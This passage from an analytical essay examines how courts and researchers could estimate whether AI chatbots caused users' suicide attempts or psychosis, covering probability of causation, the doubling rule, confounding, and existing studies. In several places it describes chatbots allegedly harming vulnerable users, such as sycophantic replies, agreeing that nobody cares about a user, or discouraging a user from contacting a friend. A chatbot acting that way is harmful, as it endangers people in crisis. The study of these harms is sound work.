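| 80 | 50 | 70 | 53% |
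| 150 | 120 | 0 | 100% |

In every row, 150 people harm themselves with the chatbot and 120 would have done so with the alternatives, so the attributable fraction is always 20%. This equals the share of cases the chatbot actually caused only in the first row, where the chatbot protects nobody. In the last row, the chatbot prevents self-harm in all 120 people who would otherwise have harmed themselves and causes it in 150 others. The totals alone cannot rule out this last case, though nobody would expect it.

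*Broadbent on the Relative Risk > 2 Argument*, a post on Tortini, a defence lawyer's blog about evidence in injury cases, doubts that such mixtures of harm and protection occur often enough to matter. It says that biological processes do not typically cause a disease in some people and prevent it in others. This objection is weaker for a chatbot than for a chemical, because a chatbot gives different replies to different people. OpenAI argues in its defence in the Raine case that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam to people who could help. If such replies save some users, the net figure understates how many others the chatbot harms. A developer's claim that its product protects many people is therefore also a reason to think that the attributable fraction underestimates the harm.

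### From a group to one claimant

For a single claimant, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity, PN, which Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write in terms of what would have happened without the exposure. In slightly simpler notation:

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Here X = 1 means that the person used the chatbot, and Y = 1 means that the harm occurred. Y₀ is the outcome for the same person without the chatbot, where 0 means no harm, and the vertical bar means "given that". PN is the probability that someone who used the chatbot and came to harm would have avoided the harm without it. It replaces the but-for test's yes-or-no answer with a probability, and many writers call it the probability of causation.

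Dawid and colleagues use the example of Ann, who has a headache, to explain why the probability of causation is hard to estimate. In a good clinical trial, the headache went away within half an hour for 30% of people who took aspirin and 12% of those who did not. These figures are all Ann needs to decide whether to take aspirin. But if she has already taken it and her headache has gone, she wants to know whether the headache would have gone anyway. A trial cannot settle that, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without aspirin.

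The trial results can still narrow the range of PN. For any exposure that raises the risk, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR and at most (1 − R₀)/R₁ or 100%, whichever is smaller.

The lower limit comes from the people who would have had the outcome with or without the exposure. Their share of the group cannot exceed R₀, the share who would have had the outcome without the exposure. The exposure must therefore have caused the outcome in at least R₁ − R₀ of the group, and dividing by R₁ gives 1 − 1/RR. The upper limit comes from the people who would have escaped the outcome without the exposure, a share 1 − R₀, because the exposure can have caused the outcome only in them. If they outnumber the actual cases, the exposure could have caused every case.

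For Ann, RR is 30/12 = 2.5, so the chance that the aspirin cured her headache is at least 60%. The upper limit is 100%, because the 88% of people who keep their headache without aspirin outnumber the 30% who lose it with aspirin.

When a harm is rare, the upper limit on the probability of causation is always 100%. In the cohort, 99,880 of the 100,000 people would have avoided serious self-harm if they had used the alternatives, far more than the 150 who harmed themselves. An RR of 1.25 is therefore compatible with any probability of causation from 20% to 100%. If the baseline is the safer version, the range is 33% to 100%.

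The upper limit falls below 100% only when R₀ and R₁ add up to more than 100%. As another invented example, suppose that 90% of heavy users sleep badly and 60% of them would have done so without the chatbot. The chance that the chatbot caused a particular user's bad sleep is then between 33% and 44%. Suicide attempts and psychotic episodes are much too rare for R₀ and R₁ to add up to more than 100%, so the upper limit for them stays at 100%.

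To get a single number, researchers have to assume that the exposure never prevents the harm, which Tian and Pearl call "no prevention". PN then equals 1 − 1/RR, provided that RR reflects only the exposure's effect. The cohort's 20% is therefore a probability of causation only if everyone who would have been harmed with the alternatives would also have been harmed with the chatbot.

Even without that assumption, a large relative risk is informative. In *Epidemiological evidence in law*, Broadbent (2015) gives the example that if smokers are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, the chance that smoking caused a typical smoker's lung cancer is at least 95%. Broadbent was criticising a South Korean Supreme Court ruling that such evidence does not necessarily establish the cause of a disease with many possible causes. He argues that the judges confused proof of certainty with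 proof that something is more likely than not. Suicide and psychosis also have many causes, but a claimant in a civil case does not have to rule out all the others with certainty.

### The doubling rule

The lower limit, 1 − 1/RR, exceeds 50% when RR exceeds 2. Some American courts have based a rule on this. They reason that if an exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, it more likely than not caused the disease in a similar person who was exposed (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011, *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*). The claimant then has enough evidence to take the question to a jury.

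Some courts have required proof that the risk doubled. According to *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025), a federal court in California in 2004 required evidence of a "doubling of the risk" to prove that silicone breast implants had caused a claimant's illness.

A French diabetes drug, benfluorex, shows how a claimant could meet the requirement. Dawid and colleagues cite a study of more than a million diabetic patients in which those who took the drug were hospitalized with heart-valve disease 3.1 times as often as the others. If that figure reflects only the drug's effect, the chance that the drug caused a typical user's disease is at least 68%. Random error means the relative risk could be from 2.4 to 4.0, so the minimum chance is between 58% and 75%. That whole range is above 50%, so a claimant would not need the exact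 figure.

Courts err when they reverse the rule and conclude that an RR below 2 means a probability below 50%. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), the epidemiologist Sander Greenland called treating the attributable fraction as the probability of causation without qualification one of the most common errors of expert witnesses. By then the error had entered court precedents and legislation. An RR of 1.25 gives a minimum probability of 20%, but the true probability could be 80% if the chatbot hastened many attempts or protected many people. Greenland and Robins had already warned that using the excess fraction under a 50% rule is biased against claimants.

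Tortini, arguing for the defence, accepts that the true probability of causation may exceed the attributable fraction, but says the claimant has the burden of proving that it does. On this argument, if the claimant's only evidence is an RR of 2 or less, the possibility that the chatbot hastened or prevented other cases is speculation, and the defendant should win. Tortini also objects that an exposure fails the but-for test if the case would have occurred anyway.

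He is right about the claimant who has no other evidence, because a range from 20% to 100% does not establish a probability above 50%. But an expert who tells the jury that the probability is 20% is claiming more than the data support, since the range does not establish a probability below 50% either. The difference matters when there is other evidence, such as a log in which the chatbot talked a user out of phoning a friend. If a court requires an RR of 2 before a case can go to the jury, the jury will never see the log. His but-for objection also works only if an earlier attempt counts as the same harm as a later one, which is doubtful when the two would have been months apart.

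He suggests that researchers could test for hastening by looking at when people fall ill. If exposed people became ill earlier than others, RR would be higher early in the study. That would be useful evidence, but it would not show how many people the exposure affected, because hastening many cases by a little can produce the same overall pattern as hastening a few cases by a lot.

The doubling rule also has an awkward consequence for vulnerable people. Suppose that half of the invented cohort have attempted suicide before and half have not, and that the baseline is the safer version:

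| Invented half of the cohort | Cases with the chatbot | Cases with the safer version | RR | Lower limit for PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempt | 105 | 80 | 1.31 | 24% |
| No earlier attempt | 45 | 20 | 2.25 | 56% |

The chatbot adds 25 cases to each half, but under a strict doubling rule only claimants without an earlier attempt could go to a jury. The more likely someone was to come to harm anyway, the more cases the chatbot must add to double the risk. The rule therefore protects developers most against claims from the people at greatest risk, even if the chatbot harms as many of them as of others.

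The rule is also all or nothing, which some commentators have criticised, according to Green and colleagues. If a faulty chatbot raised the number of cases from 100 to 210, the developer might have to compensate all 210 people, including about 100 who would have been harmed anyway. If it raised the number to 190, the developer might pay nobody, despite the 90 extra cases. Some lawyers would prefer payments in proportion to the probability, but Sanders, Faigman and colleagues report in *Differential Etiology* that most courts have resisted this. Outside the courts, South Korea has calculated the probability of causation in compensation cases over radiation-related cancer since 2005 (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018, *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*).

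### Ruling out other causes

Several courts treat an RR of 2 only as a guide. Green and colleagues cite a case about dry-cleaning chemicals in which a New Jersey federal court wrote that reaching an RR of 2 was no "password" and that judges should weigh the figure with everything else. Facts about the claimant can therefore change how high the RR needs to be. Green and colleagues describe a disease in which genes account for half of the cases that occur without the exposure. If a test shows that the claimant does not have those genes, an RR only slightly above 1.5 might be enough.

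In the cohort, an RR of 1.5 means 100 baseline cases and 50 extra ones. If an investigator can rule out a cause that accounts for 50 of the baseline cases, the claimant must be one of the remaining 100, of which the chatbot added 50. This raises the lower limit on the probability of causation from 33% to 50%.

Lawyers call this process of elimination differential etiology. According to Sanders and colleagues, courts and lawyers invented it, and experts have no body of science to consult when they use it. Their example is a woman who developed diabetes after taking the cholesterol drug Lipitor. She was also overweight, had high blood pressure and a diabetic parent, and was at an age when diabetes becomes more common. An expert could use group studies to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, but would have much less evidence that Lipitor, rather than one of the other factors, caused hers.

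Most claimants in the chatbot cases are in her position. They cannot rule out depression or bipolar disorder as a cause, because they have one of these conditions. Elimination also works poorly when many of a harm's causes are unknown, as Green and colleagues warn, and nobody can list everything that might lead a person to attempt suicide on a given night.

A developer also cannot assume that the illness is a rival explanation. The judges' manual that contains the *Reference Guide* has been in its fourth edition since 31 December 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. A passage on genes, quoted in Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), advises judges to ask whether a genetic variation acts independently of the exposure and whether it is a competing cause in the claimant's case. Bipolar disorder is a competing explanation if it would have produced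 the episode without the chatbot. If the chatbot acts by aggravating the disorder, both are component causes of the same case, and the presence of the disorder is not evidence against the chatbot as a cause.

Tortini criticizes the manual's chapter for giving too little attention to people whose genes make them ill without any outside chemical. Developers can make a similar point about mental illness. A manic episode can begin with no obvious trigger, so the fact that a vulnerable person was using a chatbot does not prove that the vulnerability and the chatbot acted together to cause it.

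### Heavy users and everyone else

A group's relative risk is an average, and it may describe hardly anyone in the group. Green and colleagues quote an example in which an RR of 1.5 comes from a fivefold risk in 10% of people and a 1.1-fold risk in the other 90%. Suppose that the invented cohort, with forums, videos or search as the baseline, divides as follows:

| Invented group | People | Cases with the chatbot | Cases with the alternatives | RR | Lower limit for PN |
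|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10,000 | 45 | 15 | 3 | 67% |
| Other users | 90,000 | 105 | 105 | 1 | 0% |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 150 | 120 | 1.25 | 20% |

A heavy user who harmed himself would now pass the doubling test easily, though the cohort as a whole falls far short of it. The statistics would not support another user's claim at all. An expert who applied the overall figure of 20% to both would understate the statistical support for the first claim and overstate it for the second.

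The range for one person can even lie entirely outside the range for the group. In *Causes of Effects*, Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021) imagine a vaccine trial and calculate the chance that a person would survive with the vaccine and die without it. The trial's results put that chance at 10% to 50% for the whole population, 55% to 75% for people of one ancestry, and at most 25% for people of the other. The overall range applies only to someone whose ancestry is unknown.

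Subgroups can also reveal effects that cancel out in the totals. If there were 60 cases among the heavy users instead of 45, and 90 among the others instead of 105, the totals would still be 150 and 120. But the chatbot would have caused the harm in at least 45 of the heavy users, so the lower limit for a case picked at random would rise from 20% to 45/150, or 30%. The overall comparison would not show that the chatbot was protecting some of the lighter users.

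Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, again with made-up numbers. In one half of a population, an exposure raises the risk of an outcome from 10% to 40%. In the other half, it lowers the risk from 80% to 10%. The overall risk falls from 45% to 25%, so RR is below 1 and a court might conclude that the exposure caused nothing. Yet of every 50 cases among the exposed, 40 come from the half that it harms, and at least 30 of those would not have occurred without it, so the chance that the exposure caused a randomly chosen case is at least 60%. Likewise, a chatbot could prevent many suicides overall and still be the probable cause of most of those that occurred.

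In a lawsuit, each side would choose the subgroups that help its case. The family might cite rates among people who used the chatbot for four hours a night, while the developer might cite rates among people with three earlier suicide attempts. The user belongs to both groups and to many others. Groups that resemble him more closely contain fewer people, so their rates are less reliable.

### Confounding and other assumptions

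All these calculations use R₀, the risk the users would have had without the chatbot. No study can observe it directly, so researchers substitute the risk among people who did not use the chatbot or used it less. The substitution fails if those people differ from the users in other ways that affect the risk, a problem called confounding.

The invented heavy users show how large the error can be. Their rate of self-harm is 45 in 10,000, or 0.45%, and the rate among other users is 105 in 90,000, or about 0.12%. A researcher who compared the two groups would report an RR of about 3.9 and an attributable fraction of 74%. The true figures are lower, at 3 and 67%, because the heavy users were somewhat more at risk to begin with. If the chatbot had no effect on heavy users and all 45 would have harmed themselves anyway, the researcher would see the same rates and still report an RR of 3.9. Heavy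 use may be a sign of growing distress, so such a study could pass the doubling test by a wide margin even if the chatbot had no effect.

Confounding can also reverse an apparent effect. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, 68% of patients who take a drug recover, compared with 54% of those who do not. But men recover much more often than women, with or without the drug, and are also more likely to take it. Within each sex, patients who take the drug recover less often than those who do not. Adjusting for sex shows that at most 7 of the 314 recoveries among drug users could be due to the drug.

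Random assignment largely removes the problem because chance decides who gets the exposure. But researchers cannot knowingly expose people to something they suspect is harmful, as a teaching guide from the National Academies points out, so they usually have to observe people who chose the exposure themselves. Small relative risks are especially hard to trust in such studies. Tortini's *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)* cites the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto, who warned that separating a real effect from bias is extremely difficult when RR lies between 1 and 2. Both of the cohort's overall figures, 1.25 and 1.5, fall in that range.

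If researchers have a trustworthy estimate of what would happen without the exposure, they can use Tian and Pearl's method to combine it with ordinary observations. They subtract the number of cases there would be if nobody were exposed from the actual number, then divide by the number of cases among exposed people. Suppose an experiment showed that the cohort would have 120 cases if nobody used the chatbot heavily, and records show 150 cases, 45 of them among heavy users. The result is (150 − 120)/45 = 67%, which corrects the misleading 74%. It is the exact probability of causation if heavy use never prevents self-harm, and a lower limit if it sometimes does.

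Other assumptions concern how well the claimant matches the people studied. Green and colleagues note that a study of people who smoked half a pack a day is of little use for estimating the risk to someone who smoked two. Results for one version of a chatbot are similarly of little use for judging another. Combined exposures need their own studies. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about tenfold and asbestos about fivefold, but together they raise it 50- to 60-fold, so neither figure alone gives the probability of causation for a smoker who worked with asbestos. Likewise, nobody could assume that a chatbot's average effect would hold for a user who was also taking stimulants and hardly sleeping.

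### Estimating the probability without assuming "no prevention"

Until recently, most methods for estimating PN assumed that there was no hidden confounding and that the exposure never prevented the harm. Zhang and colleagues allow for the exposure sometimes preventing the harm, and use a randomised experiment to address hidden confounding. They calculate lower and upper limits on PN within subgroups, average them, and add a margin for random error. They also prove that narrowing the limits further would require more data or more assumptions.

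The margin of error for the lower limit is hard to calculate. For each subgroup, the lower limit counts the chatbot's added risk if it is positive and zero otherwise. When the true effect in a subgroup is close to zero, chance determines whether the estimate is positive or negative, and the usual formulas for random error don't work. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that few people belong to subgroups in which the exposure has almost no effect.

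That may be reasonable for a drug that strongly affects most patients. It would fail in the invented cohort, where the chatbot does not change the risk for 90,000 of the 100,000 users, and it may well fail for real chatbots. Zhang and colleagues suggest using broader subgroups in such cases, but that would lose some of the detail that distinguishes a heavy user from everyone else.

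## What studies of chatbot users show so far

Calculating an attributable fraction requires the rate of harm among chatbot users and a baseline rate. None of the main studies published by December 2026 provides both for suicide, self-harm or psychosis. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no research that followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide. According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of chatbots used for company and support, researchers have documented harms such as dependence in some groups but have not yet measured these harms at the population level.

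The existing research consists mostly of estimates of distress among users, counts of cases, surveys of milder symptoms and trials on loneliness.

### Distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, the figure the plaintiffs' lawyers cited for August 2025, that would be about a million people in the first group and 490,000 in the second, with some people in both.

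These percentages do not measure ChatGPT's effect on its users. Nearly everyone who phones a crisis line is in distress, but the crisis line did not cause it. Likewise, the 0.15% includes people who would have been suicidal that week anyway, and it may include others whom ChatGPT made worse. A rise in the figure next year could mean that the chatbot was harming more people or that more people in crisis were turning to it. The estimate is also based on what people wrote and does not track whether they went on to attempt suicide.

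The estimates also depend heavily on the detection system. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 users are planning suicide. A system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users will flag about 190 people. The company would then report 0.19% when the true figure was 0.1%, and more than half of the people flagged would not be planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that small changes in its methods could change the results significantly.

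Sam Altman gave another widely repeated figure in an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in September 2025. He started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that about 10% of the world's population talked to ChatGPT. He estimated from this that 1,500 people a week had talked to it and still died by suicide, and said the company probably hadn't saved their lives.

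Altman got the figure of 1,500 by assuming that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. We would expect that rate if ChatGPT made no difference and its users were otherwise typical, so the figure can't be a count of deaths that ChatGPT caused. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, because Altman used no data on how often users actually die by suicide. His remark about not saving these people implies a comparison with a chatbot better at preventing suicide, but nobody knows how many of the 1,500 would have lived if they had used one.

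### Counts from medical records

A Danish group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of 53,974 patients in the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. The notes were written between September 2022 and June 2025, and 181 of them, about 126 patients, contained at least one of these terms. Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed the mental health of 38 patients. The main problem was delusions for 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and an eating disorder for five.

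The 38 patients are 0.07% of all those in the records, but that isn't the risk of being harmed by a chatbot. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so nobody knows how many patients used one or how many cases the notes missed. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says he suspects far more cases have gone undetected. He also attributes part of the increase in such notes to growing awareness among staff. The count could also be too high, because the researchers classed a case as potentially harmful even if the chatbot was merely the object of a delusion. They point out that the notes do not show what would have happened without the chatbot.

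*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, the researchers found 28 with a psychotic disorder that chatbot use seemed to have worsened. They classed the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18, as the object of a delusion in six, and as a catalyst for new symptoms in previously healthy people in three. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode.

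The researchers describe this as a cohort study, but it gives no relative risk because it has no group of similar patients who did not use chatbots. They compared the 28 patients with others who also had psychotic disorders and either used AI for ordinary purposes or had delusions about it but no recorded chatbot use. The raters also had to decide from the notes whether a chatbot had made someone worse, which is what a study of causation would have to establish.

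In 24 of the 28 cases, staff recorded the chatbot use after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits the complaint that GPT-4o was unusually sycophantic. But the months after the release make up more than half of the study period, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were probably growing, so most cases would likely have come later even if GPT-4o had been no worse than earlier models. Bergson and colleagues accept that they cannot show causation. They also say that their prevalence of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07%, but the comparison means little because their figure is the share of psychiatric patients with a recorded case over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of ChatGPT users who showed possible signs in one week.

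### Cases in the news

Selective reporting is a bigger problem in the press. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026 about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a recorded outcome, 35 reported a suicide. Where the person's age and the severity were known, 19 of 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults under 65.

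The figures count articles, so a death covered by five newspapers counts five times. Journalists are also more likely to hear about a case, and to write about it, if someone has died or a family has sued. Of the 45 articles for which the researchers recorded information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A student who became paranoid after a week of late-night conversations and then recovered would probably never appear in such a collection. The figures therefore don't show that most psychiatric harms linked to chatbots are fatal, or that they are more often fatal in children.

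The articles also omit much of what an investigator would need. In 38 of them, the person's psychiatric history was unreported or unknown, and only four explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation for the harm. The articles usually relied on chat logs or screenshots as evidence, and only one relied on a police or medical report. Collections of such articles can alert researchers to a possible danger, as early reports of a drug's side effects do, but they can't show how often the harm occurs.

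### Surveys of depression

Surveys include people who use chatbots little or not at all. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 20,847 adults in spring 2025, about 10% of whom used AI at least daily. Participants completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. After adjustment for age, income and other background factors, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it. The difference was smaller, at 0.86 points, for people who used it several times a day.

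Perlis and colleagues found that the odds of at least moderate depression were 29% higher among people who used AI at least daily. They measured AI use and depression at the same time, and they write that their results are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more. About a quarter of the sample had depression at that level, so the odds ratio of 1.29 corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.2. Putting that relative risk into the formula gives 17%, but AI would account for that share of depression among daily users only if AI use caused the whole difference in risk.

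Some evidence suggests that distressed people seek out chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study that followed adolescents over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI, partly because young people used it for company and escape. Much of the research on compulsive use doesn't show whether the symptoms or the use came first. For example, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports a correlation between problematic use and psychiatric symptoms.

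The survey also measured use crudely. Respondents reported how often they used "artificial intelligence", so an accountant who summarised documents with it every day would have given the same answer as someone who discussed his despair with a chatbot every night. They did report what they used it for, and personal use was associated with depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not.

Random mistakes in recording who uses chatbots tend to make an effect look smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in 10,000 users and 10 in 10,000 non-users harm themselves, so the relative risk is 2. If a quarter of the people in each recorded group really belong in the other, the recorded rates will be 17.5 and 12.5, and the relative risk will appear to be 1.4. Mistakes that depend on the outcome can create an effect that isn't there. After a suicide, for example, relatives may search the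 dead person's phone and find months of chatbot conversations, while nobody checks the phones of similar people who are still alive.

In a later study, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, the same researchers (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) followed people across three survey waves between June 2024 and January 2025 and analysed the data as if they came from a randomised trial. They compared people who used AI at least several times a week with people who used it less, weighting the data to make the groups more alike at the start. At follow-up, the difference in how the groups' depression scores had changed was 0.18 points in the frequent users' favour, which could easily be due to chance. The data were compatible with anything from 0.94 points in their favour to 0.59 points against them.

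That range excludes a difference as large as the first survey's 1.08 points, although the two studies defined frequent use differently. The researchers concluded that earlier findings "may have arisen from confounding", according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*.

This is better evidence than the first survey because the researchers measured AI use before the outcome. However, only 16.3% of the participants returned for the follow-up, and people who had become seriously depressed may have been less likely to return. An average can also hide severe effects on a few people. If AI raised the scores of 1% of frequent users by 10 points and did not affect the rest, the average for frequent users would rise by only 0.1 points, far too little for this study to detect. Perlis and colleagues therefore say they cannot exclude harm to vulnerable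 people.

### Changes in what Replika users write

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", meaning their companion on the Replika app. They measured how each person's posts changed between the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika community, then compared that change with the change among similar Reddit users, a method called difference-in-differences. For instance, if depressive language rose by 5 points among Replika users and by 2 points in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 3 points.

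The researchers compared Replika users with three groups: people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who did not post about AI assistants at all. Replika users came to write more about grief and about other people, and their posts also contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

The method removes differences between people that stay the same throughout, such as a long-standing tendency to write gloomily, but not the effect of events that coincide with starting Replika. For example, someone whose wife has died may download the app and begin writing about grief in the same month. The date of a first post is also only a rough guide to when a person began using the app, and suicidal language online is only loosely related to suicide attempts. Of these studies, this one probably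 comes closest to measuring amplification, but it gives no relative risk of a clinical harm.

### A randomised trial of ChatGPT

Random assignment addresses the problem that distressed people seek out chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant both a version of ChatGPT (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the participant liked).

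By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less with other people. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the study cannot show that it caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the researchers' preregistered questions, which were about differences between kinds of chatbot and conversation. Each comparison was therefore with another version of ChatGPT or another way of using it.

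Those differences were small. People using the expressive voice scored 0.03 points lower than text users for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.11 points lower for emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. People assigned to personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. All these figures adjust for how long people used ChatGPT each day. That adjustment is questionable because the version affected how long people used ChatGPT, and the extra time may have caused part of the version's effect.

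People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent, so this comparison has the same weakness as a survey. Lonely people may have talked to it for longer, although the researchers did adjust for how lonely each person was at the start.

The trial was also far too small and short to measure any effect on suicide. In the invented cohort of vulnerable users, 150 in 100,000 seriously harmed themselves in a year. At that rate, 981 people would have about 0.1 cases in four weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 150 and 100 cases per 100,000, researchers would need to follow about 78,000 people in each group for a year.

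A case-control study needs fewer people because it starts with those who have already come to harm. Researchers might compare the earlier chatbot use of 500 people treated after a suicide attempt with that of 500 similar people who had not made one. When a harm is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. But this design is especially prone to bias from relatives and doctors looking harder for chatbot use after a crisis.

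### Users who say a chatbot helped them

Some users appear to benefit from chatbots. Zuromski and colleagues cite a survey of adult students who used an AI companion, 3% of whom said it had prevented them from attempting suicide. In the Danish records, 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, compared with 38 whom chatbots might have harmed. Some of the 18 AI companion users whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed valued the emotional support and the chance to practise social situations.

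The evidence of benefit has the same weaknesses as the evidence of harm. The students who said that a companion had prevented a suicide attempt were guessing what they would have done without it. Researchers also can't subtract these reports from reports of harm to find a net effect. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents cited in the review of adolescent research, 13.0% said that a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts, but they were a different group answering a different question.

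Trials provide stronger evidence for chatbots designed as therapy. The review of chatbots used for company and support reports fairly good evidence that these products reduce symptoms in the short term, but warns against assuming the same of general companions. A chatbot that teaches exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy may help a patient with depression, while a different chatbot may harm the same patient by agreeing that nobody cares about him.

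Another possible benefit is referral to crisis lines, which OpenAI relies on in the Raine case. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for Crisis Text Line, cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line despite the chatbots' referrals, and some found the referral distressing. Counting referrals doesn't measure the benefit, because a referral protects someone only if it changes what they do or how they feel.

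### Comparing periods within the same person

Researchers can deal with differences between people by comparing each person with themselves at another time. In an invented example, they study people who have attempted suicide and compare the day before the attempt with the same weekday a week earlier. Sixty people had a long chatbot conversation only on the day before the attempt, and 30 had one only on the earlier day. The ratio of 60 to 30 suggests that long conversations double the risk of an attempt over the following day. People who had a long conversation on both days or on neither don't affect the ratio.

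This design compares a person's days with a long chatbot conversation to their days without one, including anything they read or watched instead. A diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a history of abuse can't explain the result, because it was present on both kinds of day. A sudden crisis could explain it, for example if a man lost his job on Monday, talked to a chatbot all Tuesday and attempted suicide on Wednesday. The design would also miss slow effects, such as withdrawal from friends over months.

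More frequent measurement would help establish what came first. Zuromski and colleagues suggest following adolescents at high risk, for example after a stay in a psychiatric hospital, and asking them several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and sources of support. If participants also shared their chat transcripts, researchers could check whether suicidal thoughts increased before or after a conversation, and whether the chatbot's replies made a difference. By comparing conversations that contain a particular fault with similar ones that don't, they could better estimate what would have happened if the fault had been fixed.

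### Staggered releases and withdrawals

A company could also release a safer version in some places before others. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If a random half of its users had received the update a month after the rest, researchers could have compared serious self-harm in the two groups during that month. The baseline would have been the group with the updated chatbot, including anyone in it who left for something else. But once a company has evidence that a fix works, it would be hard to justify delaying it for research.

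Withdrawing a chatbot gives a different baseline. If one country blocked a chatbot and its neighbour did not, comparing the two countries would show what happens when people lose it and turn to forums, search or a rival. If the company withdrew one model and moved its users to another, the baseline would be the replacement.

A chatbot's effects would be hard to see in national statistics. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 suicides a year, and a safer chatbot would prevent 10 of them. Chance alone could easily move the yearly total by 60 in either direction, so researchers could not detect a fall of 10. They would need to study the chatbot's heavy users, which would require the company's data.

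### Linking chat logs to health records

Chatbot companies have records of who used which version, for how long, and what the chatbot replied, while health services have records of who was later treated for self-harm or psychosis. Linking these records would remove much of the guesswork about chatbot use. In the Danish study, for example, researchers could have identified users whom no doctor had asked about chatbot use, including those who stayed well.

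The baseline would depend on the comparison group. Comparing heavy users with similar patients who didn't use a chatbot would estimate the effect of chatbot use as a whole, subject to the usual problems of confounding. Comparing users of two versions of a chatbot would estimate the effect of replacing one version with the other.

Researchers could also use the fact that a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. If two people with similar histories write similar messages about suicide, chance partly decides which of them gets a harmful reply. Researchers could study many such pairs and compare what happened to the people who got a harmful reply with what happened to those who got a better one from the same chatbot. This would come closer than any existing study to measuring the effect of a single faulty reply, provided they accounted for the whole conversation and not just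 the last message.

Such a study would need very many participants, strong privacy protection and the company's cooperation. It would be less useful if only people who felt well agreed to share their data, or if users talked to a second chatbot whose logs were missing. The company should not be able to choose which versions the researchers examine or whether they publish, since it may be a defendant in cases that depend on the results.

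## When the user's own act ends the developer's liability

Even if linked records or an unusually clear chat log proved that a man would still be alive had a chatbot answered him differently, his family could lose a lawsuit against the developer. Courts also require proximate cause, which makes a defendant liable for only some of the harms it caused. Developers can argue that a suicide or a crime falls outside that limit because it was the user's own act.

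Some courts, including Washington's, use "proximate cause" to cover factual causation as well. A finding of "no proximate cause" in those courts can mean either that the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct or that the conduct contributed to the harm but was not its legal cause.

### Foreseeability and the scope of the risk

The traditional test is whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that the conduct might lead to harm of that kind. The harm does not have to be likely. For example, a collision is a foreseeable result of jumping a red light, even though a driver who does so usually doesn't cause one.

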